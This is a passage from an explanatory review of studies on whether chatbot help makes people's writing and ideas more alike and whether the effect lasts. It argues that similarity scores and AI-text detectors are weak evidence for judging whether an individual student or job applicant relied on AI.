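No study has repeated this experiment closely. The nearest, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), asked 460 people to think of creative uses for three objects, one after another. Some people received seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object. Others received seven strategies for thinking of ideas, and a third group received nothing. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

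People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did not produce noticeably more similar ideas afterwards. This was the condition closest to using ChatGPT in the earlier study. People who had received strategies produced more similar ideas, perhaps because they kept applying the same methods to the new object.

The statistical evidence is stronger for individuals than for the group. Each person's ideas were significantly less varied after receiving strategies than after receiving no help (p = 0.017). Kumar and colleagues also describe the group's ideas as more alike, but they give no p-value for that comparison. Their experiment was far larger than the seven-day one, but people saw the model's suggestions for only a few minutes, so it can't rule out an effect that develops over several days.

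A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer offers some further support. According to PsyPost, they separately analysed studies that gave people new tasks after using AI, and found that the convergence carried over. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a few studies. These may include the seven-day experiment, in which case the meta-analysis would not be independent confirmation.

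Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI had no lasting effect on the similarity of students' essays. In their second session, about a week after the first, every student wrote another essay on the same subject without AI or the reading. The average similarity was 0.753 among students who had never been allowed AI, and the difference between the groups was 0.000.

This result is weaker evidence against persistence than it looks. The first essays had not measurably converged, so there was no known effect to persist. Students had also used AI for one session rather than five days. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.03 and is probably too narrow.

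Persistence is therefore plausible but not established. If it is real, it is unclear whether it should count as reliance. A student who learned an idea from ChatGPT last month and uses it today depends on the model roughly as another student depends on a textbook. The similarity score would be the same whether the student understood the idea or merely remembered it.

### Four combinations

Reliance and similarity can each be high or low, and the evidence includes an example of every combination.

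| | Texts alike | Texts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliance** | Camera pitches by people who took most of their text from a chatbot | Essays written with GPT-3, which supplied about a third of the text |
| **Low reliance** | Essays by students who had no AI but had all read the same introduction | Stories by people who took little from a chatbot |

The GPT-3 essays come from Padmakumar and He's experiment, in which the model had no significant effect on similarity between writers. The essays are varied only compared with what the same people wrote alone. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested a newer source of varied help, a pair of assistants with different roles, but it compared writers' access to assistants rather than their reliance on them.

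What counts as alike or varied also depends on the task. The students' unaided essays had a cosine similarity of 0.788, which was ordinary for those questions. A teacher who expected open-ended essays to differ more could easily have suspected the students of using a language model.

### Judging one writer

A teacher who treats similarity as proof of reliance will make two kinds of mistake. They will wrongly suspect a student who followed the assigned reading closely, and they will miss one who asked a chatbot for an unusual essay.

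The average effect of AI use on similarity is too small to show which individuals used it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. Suppose that AI use raised individual students' similarity scores by that amount, that the scores followed a bell curve, and that 100 students had used AI and 100 had not. If a teacher set the threshold so that only ten of the unaided students exceeded it, it would flag about 17 of the AI users. More than a third of the flagged students would not have used AI.

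With a stricter threshold, the teacher would accuse fewer innocent students but miss even more of those who had relied on a model. A larger effect would improve the odds, but the teacher would have to know that it applied to this assignment and this group of students. Even a good estimate of how many people relied on a model does not identify which ones did, as the mixture calculation showed.

AI-text detectors look for different evidence, but they don't remove the problem. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, proctors watched students who were forbidden to use AI, and a detector still flagged 6.6% of their text. The researchers suggest three explanations: some students may have used AI secretly, the detector made mistakes, and some people naturally write like AI. A teacher with one flagged essay can't tell which explanation applies.

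Judging people by similarity would also encourage them to lower their score without changing how they work. A student could ask for a less common argument, use a different chatbot or rewrite the opening. In the pitch trial, people rewarded for originality made their texts more varied, but they still used the chatbot about as much.

#### What teachers and employers could do instead

A similarity score is more useful for examining an assignment than for investigating a student. If this year's essays are more alike than unaided answers to the same question, the teacher has a reason to ask what changed. Students may have used a chatbot, followed a new handout or shared a model essay. Without accusing anyone, the teacher could bring back some variety by asking for a local example or a personal observation.

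Jo and Raghavan suggest that teachers who worry about overreliance could write marking guides that reward originality and personal voice. Their trials give this some support, since people kept less of the chatbot's text when they were rewarded for originality, though the technical quality of their work was slightly lower. But neither trial measured learning, and a student could produce an original essay without understanding the subject. The participants did a single short task for a bonus, so a marking guide might have a weaker or stronger effect over a whole course.

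A short unaided test or a conversation about the essay shows what a student has learned more directly than the essay's similarity to classmates' work does. The student may well have used AI and learned from it. A teacher who wants to ban AI for other reasons, such as fairness, needs evidence of its use, and a record of the writing process is better evidence than similarity.

Employers have a similar problem with job applications. Cover letters for one post tend to repeat the requirements in the advertisement, so careful applicants may sound alike without using a language model. An employer might also be happy to hire someone who uses AI well. That employer needs to know whether the applicant can do the work with the tools the job allows, which a supervised work sample can test.

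A polished application can mislead an employer hiring for a job that requires writing or explaining things without AI. The seven students who had ChatGPT do their work received the highest average ratings in the experiment. An employer choosing from those essays alone would probably have picked one of these students, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than anyone else's.
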